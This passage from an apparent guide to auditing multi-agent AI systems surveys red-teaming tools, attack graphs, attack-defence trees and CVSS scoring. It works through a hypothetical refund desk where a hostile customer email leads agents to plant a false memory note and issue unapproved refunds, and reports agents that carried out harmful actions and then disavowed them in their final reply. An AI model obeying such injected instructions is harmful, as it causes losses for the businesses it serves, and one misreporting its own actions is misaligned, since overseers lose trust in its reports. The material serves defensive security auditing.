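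*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security event. The shop should record the exact model version in the audit and repeat the probes whenever the model, prompts, tools or permissions change.

When a repeated probe fails, Mao and colleagues point out, either the weakness has gone or the old attack no longer suits the new system. An auditor should therefore save the reason each probe succeeded along with the email. For the third probe, the reason might be that the orchestrator never checks who approved a refund. After an update, the shop can check whether that is still true and, if so, write a new message to exploit it.

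### AutoRedClaw

Automated systems can generate far more attacks than an auditor could write by hand. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for agents like OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and skills in files and reload them for each task. "Inject" cases start with clean files and test whether outside content can get the agent to add hostile instructions to them. "Trigger" cases start with those instructions already in the files and test whether the agent acts on them. The refund desk's second and third probes divide the problem in the same way.

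The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes an ordinary task, an attack, the files and web pages they need, and a condition that the final state must meet to count as success. The software rejects a case if this condition is incomplete or already true at the start, or if the agent would never encounter the hostile text during the task. It runs each remaining case on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and keeps it only if the attack works. After 1,500 generated cases, 20.1 per cent of the inject cases and 46.1 per cent of the trigger cases had passed. Each successful case cost less than $0.10 to generate.

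Li and colleagues made a fixed benchmark of 330 cases from the results and ran it on seven agent programs with up to four models each:

| Agent program | Inject success | Trigger success | Ordinary tasks completed (inject / trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% / 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% / 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% / 53.8% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% / 50.2% |
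| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% / 61.0% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4 only) | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% / 81.7% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5 only) | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

These rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. Every case had already succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, so high attack success rates were expected for this combination. They were 81.3 and 90.7 per cent, presumably short of 100 because the agent behaved differently the second time. At most 1 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with more than 60 per cent of AutoRedClaw's inject cases on OpenClaw. The trigger rates apply only once an attacker has changed the files, so they don't measure the chance of a complete attack. SeClaw had low rates, but it finished only about half of its ordinary tasks.

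### The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, put more work into making the test environment realistic. They built over 50 simulated services across 14 fields of work, including imitations of Gmail, PayPal and Slack. An attacking agent places hostile text in prompts, tool descriptions, skills or data such as emails. Code then checks the state of the services, for instance whether an unauthorised payment went through. If the attack fails, the attacking agent revises it, up to ten times.

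The researchers tuned the attacks against a stand-in agent, such as one running GPT-5.1, and kept those that succeeded. They then used these attacks unchanged on eight other combinations of model and agent software. In 1,998 tasks with an innocent user and hostile outside content, the attack success rate ranged from 17.7 per cent for OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 to 55.7 per cent for Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 3 Pro. In 1,878 tasks where the user was the attacker, it ranged from 26.9 to 59.6 per cent. The paper calls Claude Code the most robust agent under both conditions, but its results show that attacks through hostile outside content succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5.

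The success of the attacks depended heavily on their wording. When the researchers directly asked the agents to pursue the same harmful goals, almost all refused, and success was close to zero. Success also varied with the type of work. With hostile outside content, the success rate against Claude Code was 56.0 per cent for coding, 23.4 per cent for customer service and zero for research.

Keeping only attacks that had worked on the stand-in probably raised the success rates, while reusing those attacks without adapting them to each agent probably lowered the rates. The results are useful for comparing agents, although the comparison may be unfair to agents that resemble the stand-in. The shop can't use the results to work out how often an attack on its own refund desk would succeed.

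Chen and colleagues also found that some agents carried out a harmful action and then refused it in their final reply, so the reply alone would have been misleading.

### Testing the audit with planted flaws

An audit method can miss flaws or report ones that aren't there. To measure this, someone other than the auditor can plant known flaws in a copy of the system. Recall is the share of planted flaws that the audit finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. If a colleague plants ten flaws in a copy of the refund desk system and the auditor reports twelve findings, eight of which match planted flaws, recall is 80 per cent. Precision is 67 per cent if the other four findings are wrong, and higher if any of them are real flaws that nobody planted.

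*Agent Audit* (2026) shows why both recall and precision are necessary. The tool, which scans agents' code and settings, found 40 of 42 known flaws (95 per cent recall) and raised six false alarms (87 per cent precision). Semgrep, a general code scanner, raised no false alarms but found only ten of the flaws. Agent Audit does not test running agents for prompt injection, so its recall and precision do not cover it. Lv and colleagues' figure of 63 per cent for confirmed attack paths resembles precision and does not account for flaws that their tool never suggested.

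Testing whether agents do their jobs is a poor way to find missing restrictions. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults, one at a time, in ten multi-agent systems running GPT-4.1 mini. In 177 of the faulty versions, an agent could be led to use a tool that the original design forbade. Three ordinary kinds of test set caught between 40 and 56 per cent of these. A set that tried every forbidden pairing of agent and tool necessarily caught them all, because the researchers counted only faults that this set could expose.

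Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and required the fault to appear in at least two of the runs. That rule is too strict for a security audit. If a violation happens in 20 per cent of runs, it will appear in at least two of three runs only about 10 per cent of the time, but in at least one about 49 per cent of the time.

Tests must also reach the planted flaws. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) points out that a defect can affect only the scenarios that reach it. If two of 50 tests involve the payments agent, even a complete failure there lowers the overall pass rate by at most four percentage points. An agent can also hide a fault by working around it. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), an automated tester caught on average 28 of 32 planted faults in agents'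 prompts but only 17 of 29 in their tools, partly because the agents often worked out the correct value when a tool gave a wrong one.

The list of known flaws can itself be wrong. *AgentXploit* found eight real vulnerabilities that were not on its list, and its score gave no credit for them. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), some records that were supposed to contain one planted defect contained two, so the first scoring penalised correct findings. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) notes that an entry can be so vague that it matches any similar finding, or so specific that it misses a correct finding worded differently. A person should therefore review every unmatched finding before counting it as a false alarm.

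A match should also require the right location. *SkillSecurer* (2026) plants injections in agents' skill files and reports separately how often a scanner flags a file for any reason and how often it identifies the planted part. A scanner that flagged every file would score 100 per cent on the first measure even if it located none of the injections.

A method requires computing, time to prepare tests and time to check findings. AutoRedClaw's ten cents per case covers only generation. Chen and colleagues spent about $120,000 on model use and 16,000 hours of expert work on their platform and benchmark. For a shop with one refund desk, the main expense is probably staff time spent on false alarms, which is another reason to measure precision.

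Automated auditors vary between runs as much as the agents they test do. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against identical vulnerable software. The number of runs that fully exploited it ranged from 25 to 85 by model. A tool that finds a flaw in 25 per cent of its runs needs 11 independent runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once.

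## How are attack chains found without running them?

An auditor can find an attack chain by working out which parts of a system can influence which others, then looking for a route from something an attacker controls to something harmful. This requires only the system's code, settings and logs. Some of the suspected chains are impossible in practice, so the auditor still has to decide which to test.

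### Drawing the system as a graph

An audit graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. The nodes are agents, tools, memories and permissions. An edge means that one node calls another or passes data to it. Edges have a direction, because an agent that can read a memory can't necessarily write to it. The auditor marks on the graph where known weaknesses and guardrails apply. An attack chain is a path that starts at an input an attacker controls and ends at a harmful action.

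Attack graphs come from conventional network security. According to *Thinking in Graphs* (2026), Phillips and Swiler introduced them, Sheyner and colleagues generated them automatically, and tools such as MulVAL and NetSPA extended them to larger networks. A node in these older graphs is usually a condition, such as the attacker having an account on a server, and an edge is an action that leads from one condition to the next.

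*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL, which works from facts and rules, to multi-agent systems. The facts include which agents take input from users, which agents send each other messages, which language model each agent runs on and which guardrails are missing. Under one rule, an agent is open to prompt injection if it takes user input, its model has a suitable known weakness and nothing cleans the input. Under another, the attack extends to the next agent if that agent receives messages from the first, has a weakness of its own and can reach the internet. Applying the rules in turn produces the attack path.

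In one case study, the path began with an instruction planted in a travel request. A research agent followed it to a malicious website, and an itinerary agent then sent the traveller to a dangerous place. The study shows that such a graph can describe a chain. But the researchers wrote the rules for the attacks they modelled, so it is weak evidence that the method would find a chain nobody had suspected.

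### The refund desk as a graph

For the refund desk, the chain from the first section becomes this path:

customer's email → intake agent → shared memory → orchestrator → payments agent → permission to refund up to $500 → refund tool

| Edge | Weakness | Guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Email to intake agent | The agent may follow instructions in the email | The agent has no payment tool |
| Intake agent to shared memory | A note may not show that its content came from a customer | None |
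| Shared memory to orchestrator | The orchestrator may treat a note as a staff instruction | None |
| Orchestrator to payments agent | Neither agent checks the supervisors' record of approvals | None |
| Payments agent to refund tool | The agent may request a refund that nobody approved | The $500 limit |

Neither guardrail breaks the path, and the $500 limit only caps the loss from each refund.

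Drawing the remaining edges reveals two more paths. All four agents share the memory, so the payments agent may read the false note itself. If the orchestrator sends it a genuine request to refund $15, it might pay $400 instead because of the note. The other path starts at the checkout page, where customers can type a delivery note. The records agent reads it with the rest of the order and may repeat it to the orchestrator. Labelling every memory entry with its source would help with the first two paths but not the third. If the payment software checked each refund against the supervisors' system, it would block all three.

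Most of this graph comes from a configuration review. Traces help fill the gaps, because some connections exist only when the system runs, for example when an agent loads a new tool during a task. Auditors can miss a real chain if the graph lacks an edge, and false edges make them waste time on impossible chains.

### Agent Audit: reading the code and settings

*Agent Audit* presents a tool of the same name that automates part of this reading. The tool sends Python code, credentials, connection settings and privilege settings to four specialised scanners, then merges their results under 57 rules.

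The code scanner first looks for functions that developers have marked as agent tools. A suspicious operation inside one starts with a confidence of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in an ordinary function, because an agent may pass hostile text to a tool. The scanner then traces data from sources such as function inputs or model output to dangerous operations such as running a command or querying a database. If it finds a step that checks or cleans the data, it multiplies the confidence by 0.20.

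The other scanners look for passwords and keys, excessive file access, tools from unverified suppliers, and programs that run with administrator rights. The tool then sorts its findings by confidence score: at least 0.92 for immediate action, at least 0.60 for a warning, and at least 0.30 for information. It suppresses anything lower as a likely false alarm.

These thresholds can hide real flaws. A dangerous operation in an agent's tool starts at 0.90, but one recognised check reduces it to 0.18, which is low enough to suppress. One of these checks only confirms that an input has the right type, such as text. A hostile instruction to the refund desk is also text, so it would pass.

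Agent Audit has two kinds of scan suitable for a non-destructive audit. One scanned 22,009 lines of Python in 0.87 seconds. The other, run with a separate command, connects to a running tool server and checks the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions without executing any of the tools.

Agent Audit traces data only within one function, which is its main limitation for finding chains. The refund desk's chain passes through several programs and a stored note, so the tool might flag a weak point along the way but would not connect it to the payment.

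The presence of a dangerous operation in a program is weak evidence that an attacker can use it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) compares three agent tools that run the same system command. One passes the agent's input to the command, another replaces that input with a fixed value, and the third passes it on only if it is on a list of permitted values. A scanner that looks only for the command would treat all three alike.

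Cui's tool, AgentSecGraph, found 23,866 sensitive operations in 65 collections of agent code. It traced a possible influence from an input to the operation in 41 per cent of cases and found a possible guardrail in 13 per cent. The edges in its graph have names such as "may cross" and "may guard", because the code alone does not prove that data will take a route or that a guardrail works. Cui then reproduced 22 behaviours under controlled conditions, replacing some of the harmful effects with stand-ins. One was a confirmed vulnerability, one was still under review, and the other 20 did not qualify as vulnerabilities because of existing protections or limits on use. The 22 were not a random sample, so they do not give a failure rate for the whole set, but they show that an agent can perform a sensitive operation without that being a vulnerability.

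### AgentLens: deriving paths and triggering them

AgentLens, the tool that Lv and colleagues built to audit coding agents, combines a graph with live tests. It works in six steps:

1. **Map the components.** It reads the code and settings, makes a node of each model interface, tool and memory, and adds edges for calls and for the flow of data and control.
2. **Attach weaknesses and guardrails.** Some weaknesses come from public reports about similar components. Others come from Claude Code, a coding agent, which searches the source code using ten sets of instructions based on OWASP's list for agentic applications.
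3. **Derive the paths.** Starting from each input an attacker could control, it follows the edges to operations such as running a command or changing a file. It drops paths that lie entirely inside longer ones. If several paths share the same start, end and weaknesses, it keeps one.
4. **Write an attack for each path.** A language model receives the path with its weaknesses and guardrails, and writes text intended to get through.
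5. **Build a conversation around the attack.** Some operations happen only partway through a task, so the model writes up to five turns of ordinary-looking work and places the attack in one of them.
6. **Run it in a controlled copy.** The tool checks for a violation that the researchers defined beforehand, and security experts review the result.

The first three steps do not run any of the agents being audited. An auditor who has no safe copy of the system can stop after the third step and still have a list of suspected paths.

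AgentLens also ranks the paths for auditors who can't test them all. It adds up the severity of the weaknesses on each path, measures the path's length, and divides each figure by the largest for any path. A path's priority is 0.7 times its scaled severity minus 0.3 times its scaled length. If the refund desk's three paths had equal total severity, the one that skips the orchestrator would score 0.44 and the two longer ones 0.40. Subtracting length reflects a reasonable assumption that a shorter path is easier to complete.

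Lv and colleagues tested every path they kept:

| Agent | Weak points marked | Paths | Validated vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities as a share of paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Average | 107 | 14 | 8.8 | 62.86% |

The average audit took about 40 minutes. Goose had by far the most weak points but no more attack paths than MetaGPT, which suggests that the number of weak points is a poor guide to the number of attack paths.

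The overall figure is 62.86 per cent, but it varies widely between agents. Many of these paths were also simpler than the refund desk's chain, with about two weak points on average and only one in MetaGPT. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a suspected chain across four agents would prove real.

One path in Aider shows how weaknesses combine. An attacker who controls a project's README file includes the address of an internal cloud service and describes it as documentation. One function finds the address and asks the user whether Aider should fetch it, and another fetches the page. Neither function checks where the address leads. The confirmation doesn't stop the attack, because the request looks plausible and the user approves it. AgentLens triggered the flaw, which is now CVE-2026-10177.

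Lv and colleagues compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, which searches for single prompts that trigger dangerous operations. On Langflow, a program for building AI applications, AgentLens found 11 validated vulnerabilities, AgentFuzz found 3 and Agent Audit found none. On Aider, AgentLens found 8, AgentFuzz found none and Agent Audit found 3. Some of Agent Audit's alarms on Langflow concerned dummy keys in test files, although it is supposed to give test files less weight. AgentFuzz traced 171 call chains in Aider, but none of the 30 messages it generated reached a dangerous operation.

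These results support combining a graph with live tests, but they come from AgentLens's own developers and cover only two programs. Agent Audit is much faster and doesn't run the program being audited, so an auditor could reasonably use it first.

### Attack-defence trees

An attack tree starts from one harmful goal and breaks it down into the steps that would achieve it, whereas a graph shows every connection. An attack-defence tree adds the measures that make each step harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies such trees to a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. The method needs only a design, so auditors can use it before any code exists.

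In the tree, an OR node requires only one of the steps below it, an AND node requires all of them, and an ordered AND node requires all of them in sequence. The goal "the shop pays a refund it does not owe" would sit above an OR node whose branches are the refund desk's three paths. Each path would be an ordered AND, because the orchestrator cannot act on a false note until somebody has written it.

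Nagaraja and Bahsi give each step the exploitability value of a similar published vulnerability. This value is the part of a CVSS score that measures how easy an attack is. At an OR node they carry the highest value upwards, because an attacker will choose the easiest option. At an AND node, ordered or not, they carry the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack. They add the impact only once, at the goal, so that they don't count the same harm repeatedly in a chain with many steps.

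Their main example is an attacker who wants to change the assistant's medical advice through prompt injection. The attacker first needs a way to influence the prompt. Five are available:

- taking over a user's computer (3.89)
- taking over a user's account (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting the web session (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The OR node takes the highest value, 3.89. The injection also scores 3.89, so the lower of the two is 3.89. Adding an impact of 3.60 and rounding up gives a final score of 7.5 out of 10.

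The researchers then recalculated the path with different defences:

| Defences | Getting access | Injecting the prompt | Whole path | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Protect all five ways in | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean and separate the prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Protect all five ways in and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

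Protecting users' computers achieves only part of the possible reduction, because the attacker can still use an account. Fixing the refund desk's shared memory would also achieve only part of it if the delivery-note path stayed open.

The last row shows a limitation of the scoring method. Once all five ways in are well protected, adding human approval doesn't change the score, because the path takes its value from the hardest stage, which is already 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval for dangerous actions, and a shop should require it for large refunds even when it doesn't change the score.

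Taking the lowest value also ignores the number of difficult steps. Multiplying the refund desk's success rates for the first three links (90, 50 and 40 per cent) gives 18 per cent for all three, but the lowest rate is 40 per cent. Gandhi and colleagues multiply attack success rates from published tests along a path. Exploitability values are not probabilities, so multiplying them would be meaningless.

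Nagaraja and Bahsi also treat the injection as easy only if most of the ways in are easy, and they count a tie as hard. With one easy way in and one hard one, the injection therefore counts as hard, although the attacker could choose the easy one. As a result, giving the attacker an extra option can lower the path's score.

In the hospital study, 13 of the 15 branches scored 7.5 before any defences were added. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to similar assumptions about access and impact, and they consider the change in score after a defence is added more informative than the starting score. An auditor would learn more from how the branches of such a tree connect than from their scores, especially where several branches share a weak step.

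### What an unconfirmed path means

Subtracting the confirmed vulnerabilities from the 70 paths in the AgentLens study leaves 26 paths without one. Some of these were probably impossible, and guardrails may have blocked others. The tests may also have been too weak to trigger a real vulnerability.

Lv and colleagues ran AgentLens on a version of OpenClaw with 20 known vulnerabilities, and it missed 5 of them. In five repeated tests of Aider using the same graph, it found 7 or 8 vulnerabilities, so the wording of the generated attacks made some difference. AgentLens would also miss any attack that needs a conversation longer than its five-turn limit. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the five coding agents.

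*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that a failed trigger may be the test's fault. It starts from a dangerous operation and works backwards through the tools that could feed data into it. It found 2,388 possible chains in 20 open-source agent applications. In a manually checked sample, 91.5 per cent of the chains consisted entirely of real connections.

With simple prompts, the agents followed only 27 per cent of the intended chains. The researchers then compared each failed run with the intended sequence, found where the agent had diverged, and rewrote the prompt. This raised the share to 95 per cent. Many of the original failures had mundane causes, such as a missing file or a wrong file name.

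Following a chain does not prove that an attack works, because the model may refuse the hostile part. Changing the form of the hostile texts raised the share that had the intended effect from 18 to 89 per cent. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have missed many of the 365 distinct vulnerabilities that the researchers eventually confirmed, 302 of which required more than one tool.

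For each unconfirmed path, the auditor should therefore record where the attempt stopped. Suppose a hostile email to the refund desk never leads to a false note. The intake agent may have refused the instruction, which is some evidence of resistance. It may instead have stopped earlier because it couldn't find the order, in which case the auditor still doesn't know whether it would write the note.

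Code can provide much better evidence than a model's refusal that a path is closed. If the payment software rejects every refund without a matching approval, no wording of the email can change that rule, and the auditor can test it with a made-up request on the copy. The path remains closed only if the agents cannot create approvals themselves, so the auditor must also check who can write to the supervisors' system. A path blocked only by a model's refusal should stay on the list as unconfirmed, with wording that does not imply it is safe.

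### The cost of confirming a suspicion

Confirming a flaw usually takes much longer than suspecting one. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in 300 runs of an AI agent that used Qwen3.8-Flash to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent formed 9,551 hypotheses, such as that a missing check might let an attacker crash the program, and began to verify 7,301 of them. It abandoned 4,576 of those attempts (62.7 per cent) before reaching a conclusion.

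Verifying a hypothesis took 11.1 times as long on average as forming one. Verification used 73.8 per cent of the agent's time, and forming hypotheses used 7.3 per cent. The researchers used a language model to classify the agent's steps and counted ambiguous ones as verification, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. The study covers one model working on conventional software, so the exact ratio may not apply to multi-agent systems.

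The abandoned hypotheses were neither confirmed nor disproved, so the 62.7 per cent is not a false-alarm rate and is not directly comparable with the 62.86 per cent of AgentLens paths that led to a validated vulnerability.

Following false leads can also keep agents from finding real vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues mainly set out to test a defence that exploits this. They gave each program five pieces of harmless, unreachable code that looked vulnerable. With fixed limits on time and steps, agents running on five different models found 38.7 to 60.4 per cent fewer real vulnerabilities. Warning one model about the decoys helped, but it still found 37.2 per cent fewer than it did with the same warning and no decoys. False paths in an audit graph could waste an auditor's time in a similar way.

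An auditor with limited time can begin with edges that several paths share. All three refund-desk paths end with the payments agent requesting a refund, so a good first test is whether the payment software rejects an unapproved request. If it reliably does, the auditor can spend less time on the three paths. If it does not, the next test should cover the orchestrator's request to the payments agent, which two of the paths use.

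## How is a finding scored with CVSS?

The refund desk's auditor has to tell the shop how serious the weakness is. Most auditors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for this, because their clients and the public vulnerability databases already use it. FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports computer security response teams, owns the system and publishes its rules. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both currently in use, and they can give different scores for the same flaw.

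### What the score measures

A CVSS base score runs from 0 to 10 and falls into one of five bands:

| Score | Band |
|---|---|
| 9.0 to 10.0 | Critical |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | Low |
| 0.0 | None |

The base score measures severity, not risk, and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns against using it alone to assess risk. FIRST tells scorers to consider only features of the flaw that stay the same over time and across owners, and to assume the reasonable worst case. Scorers leave out the number of customers, the money a breach would cost and any danger to life. Two shops with the same flawed refund desk would therefore get the same base score, even if one issues ten refunds a year and the other ten thousand.

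Optional metrics let an owner adjust the score for factors such as its own defences or the maturity of known exploits. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 55 per cent of 196 surveyed CVSS users applied these metrics at work.

### The base metrics for an agent that reads email

CVSS version 3.1 has eight base metrics designed for conventional software, so an auditor has to decide what each one means when an attacker sends an email and an agent reads it.

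Attack Vector describes how close the attacker must be: Network, Adjacent (for example, on the same local network), Local or Physical. Network fits the refund desk better than Local, because the desk accepts email from anyone on the internet. FIRST's guidance, as Wunder and colleagues quote it, could support Local. The guidance is to choose Local when one component receives hostile data over a network and passes it to another component that has the flaw, as when a mail server hands a message to an agent. But FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* describes Local attacks as ones in which the attacker works on the target machine or tricks a person into doing something, such as opening a file, and nobody has to open anything for the intake agent. Local might suit a coding agent that reads a hostile file its user has downloaded.

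Attack Complexity is Low if the attacker can expect repeatable success, and High if success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. This is the hardest metric to apply to agents, because the same email may work on one run and fail on the next. The refund desk's first three links would all succeed only about 18 per cent of the time. Low is still reasonable, because a stranger can easily keep sending emails until one works. The case for High is that the specification's examples include repeated attempts to win a race condition, which is a flaw that works only if events happen in the right order. An agent that obeys one time in five looks similar, so the auditor should report the success rate beside the Low rating.

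Privileges Required describes the privileges an attacker must have before the attack. The agents' own permissions affect the impact, not this metric. Anyone can write to the refund desk, so the value is None. If the desk answered only logged-in customers, the value would be Low.

User Interaction is Required if a human other than the attacker must take part. An agent opening an email doesn't count because an agent is not a human user, so the value for the refund desk is None. It would be Required if a clerk had to approve each refund.

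Scope is Changed if the flaw lets an attacker harm something under a different security authority, the mechanism that decides who may do what. FIRST adds that a database used by only one application belongs to that application's scope, even if the database has its own access controls. The shop's payment service has its own access controls and serves the checkout as well as the refund desk, which supports Changed. An auditor could instead argue for Unchanged on the grounds that the shop runs everything involved and has authorised the payments agent to issue refunds.

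Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability each take the value None, Low or High. The attack reveals nothing to the stranger and leaves the payment service running, so Confidentiality and Availability are None. An unapproved refund is a loss of integrity, because the payment records now contain a transaction that should not exist. Even a limited change counts as High if it has a direct, serious consequence, and a payment to a thief arguably qualifies. An auditor who gave more weight to the $500 limit would choose Low.

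### Working out the refund desk's score

These choices give the vector AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:C/C:N/I:H/A:N, which abbreviates each metric and its value. Every value has a fixed weight. Network is 0.85, Low complexity is 0.77, and None is 0.85 for both Privileges Required and User Interaction. For the three impact metrics, High is 0.56, Low is 0.22 and None is 0.

The formula, from NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, has four steps:

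1. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
2. Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
3. Impact with Scope Changed = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 3.993
4. Score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.51, which rounds up to **8.6**

The last step always rounds up to the next tenth and caps the result at 10. The refund flaw is therefore High.

If the auditor chooses Unchanged for Scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, and the formula drops the multiplier of 1.08. The total is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. This is 1.1 points lower than the score with Scope set to Changed, although the flaw, the evidence and the possible loss are the same.

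Other choices can move it further. Each row below changes one value in the original vector:

| Changed choice | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8.6 | High |
| The attacker needs a customer account (PR:L) | 7.7 | High |
| The payment service is in the same scope (S:U) | 7.5 | High |
| A clerk must approve the refund (UI:R) | 7.4 | High |
| The email counts as a local attack (AV:L) | 7.1 | High |
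| Unreliable agents make the attack complex (AC:H) | 6.8 | Medium |
| The $500 limit makes the harm limited (I:L) | 5.8 | Medium |

Scorers can reasonably disagree about scope, complexity and integrity. A scorer who took the milder view of all three would get 3.7, which is Low. Readers can't see this from "8.6" alone, so the auditor should give a reason for each value. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it.

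The 8.6 also assumes that an attacker can complete the whole chain, although no single email has yet gone through all four links.

### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 drops Scope, which users had found confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming*. Scorers now rate the three kinds of impact twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any "subsequent systems" affected. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* says that harm to subsequent systems can include harm to people.

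The change is useful for connected agents because an attack often harms several of them in different ways. In version 3.1, a scorer who sets Scope to Changed rates only the component that suffers the worse outcome. The refund desk's vector therefore records the false payment but omits the false note in the shared memory. In version 4.0, the scorer can rate both harms, using VI for the vulnerable system's integrity and SI for the integrity of subsequent systems. A reader can then see that deleting the note and stopping the payment are separate tasks.

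The auditor still has to decide what counts as the vulnerable system. It could be the intake agent, all four agents, or the agents and the payment service together. Two auditors who set this boundary differently will produce different vectors, so the auditor should state the boundary in the report.

Two other changes affect agents. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists a new metric, Attack Requirements, which covers conditions in the target's set-up that an attack depends on. Race conditions now fall under this metric, so an auditor who thinks an unreliable agent resembles a race condition would record the unreliability there. It also splits User Interaction into Passive and Active. Tenable's examples are a routine login for Passive and disabling a security feature for Active.

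CVSS version 4.0 bases its scores on a lookup table rather than a short formula. To build the table, its designers sorted about 15 million possible vectors into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and turned the resulting order into scores. A calculator gives each vector a six-digit code for its group, with one digit for each set of related metrics, and looks up the code in the table. The table holds the score of the most severe vector in each group, and the calculator subtracts a little for milder ones.

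For example, suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet take over a system completely, without an account, special conditions or a user's help. All three impacts on that system are High, but the flaw doesn't affect other systems. Its code is 000200, which has a score of 9.3 in the table. If the impacts on other systems (SC, SI and SA) are also High, the code becomes 000100 and the score rises to 10.0.

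In the refund desk example, treating the payment service as a separate system from the agents lowers the score in CVSS 4.0 but raises it in version 3.1. If the only impact is High integrity impact, version 4.0 gives 8.7 when the auditor treats them as one system, and about a point less when the impact falls only on a subsequent system. In version 3.1, the score rises from 7.5 to 8.6 when the harm crosses a boundary. An auditor should therefore always name the version and never rank findings from both versions in one list.

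### EchoLeak's two scores

EchoLeak, an attack that used hidden prompts to make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, shows how much these choices matter in practice. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that an attacker could have used the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, to extract chat histories and internal documents. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

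Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft's score for the vulnerability as 9.3. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5, which appears to come from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST.

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Complexity, Privileges, Interaction | Network, Low, None, None | Network, Low, None, None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
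| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Changing only Scope in Microsoft's vector lowers the score to 8.2, and then removing the integrity impact lowers it to 7.5, so Scope accounts for more than half of the gap. Either view of Scope is defensible. Copilot and the documents it can read are separate services with their own access controls, but Microsoft runs both, and Copilot reads documents with its user's permissions. A company that patches Critical flaws first would prioritize this one under Microsoft's score but not under a score of 7.5.

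Both scorers chose None for User Interaction, which is also debatable. According to a description quoted by Intruder, the hostile email sits unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question, which brings the email into its context. Wunder and colleagues point out that FIRST's examples use Required for stored cross-site scripting, a similar attack in which hostile code waits on a web page until somebody visits it. Choosing Required in Microsoft's vector would lower the score from 9.3 to 8.2. In version 4.0, Passive would describe the user's part well. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, repeated the 9.3 and had no version 4.0 score.

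Microsoft and the NVD often differ on individual metrics. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025) compared what appear to be 320 metric values from 40 flaws and found that 82.2 per cent matched.

Such second opinions are becoming rarer. In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the NVD would no longer routinely score flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the NVD could not keep up. For many new agent flaws, the only public score will therefore come from the company that made the product.

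### The OWASP Risk Rating

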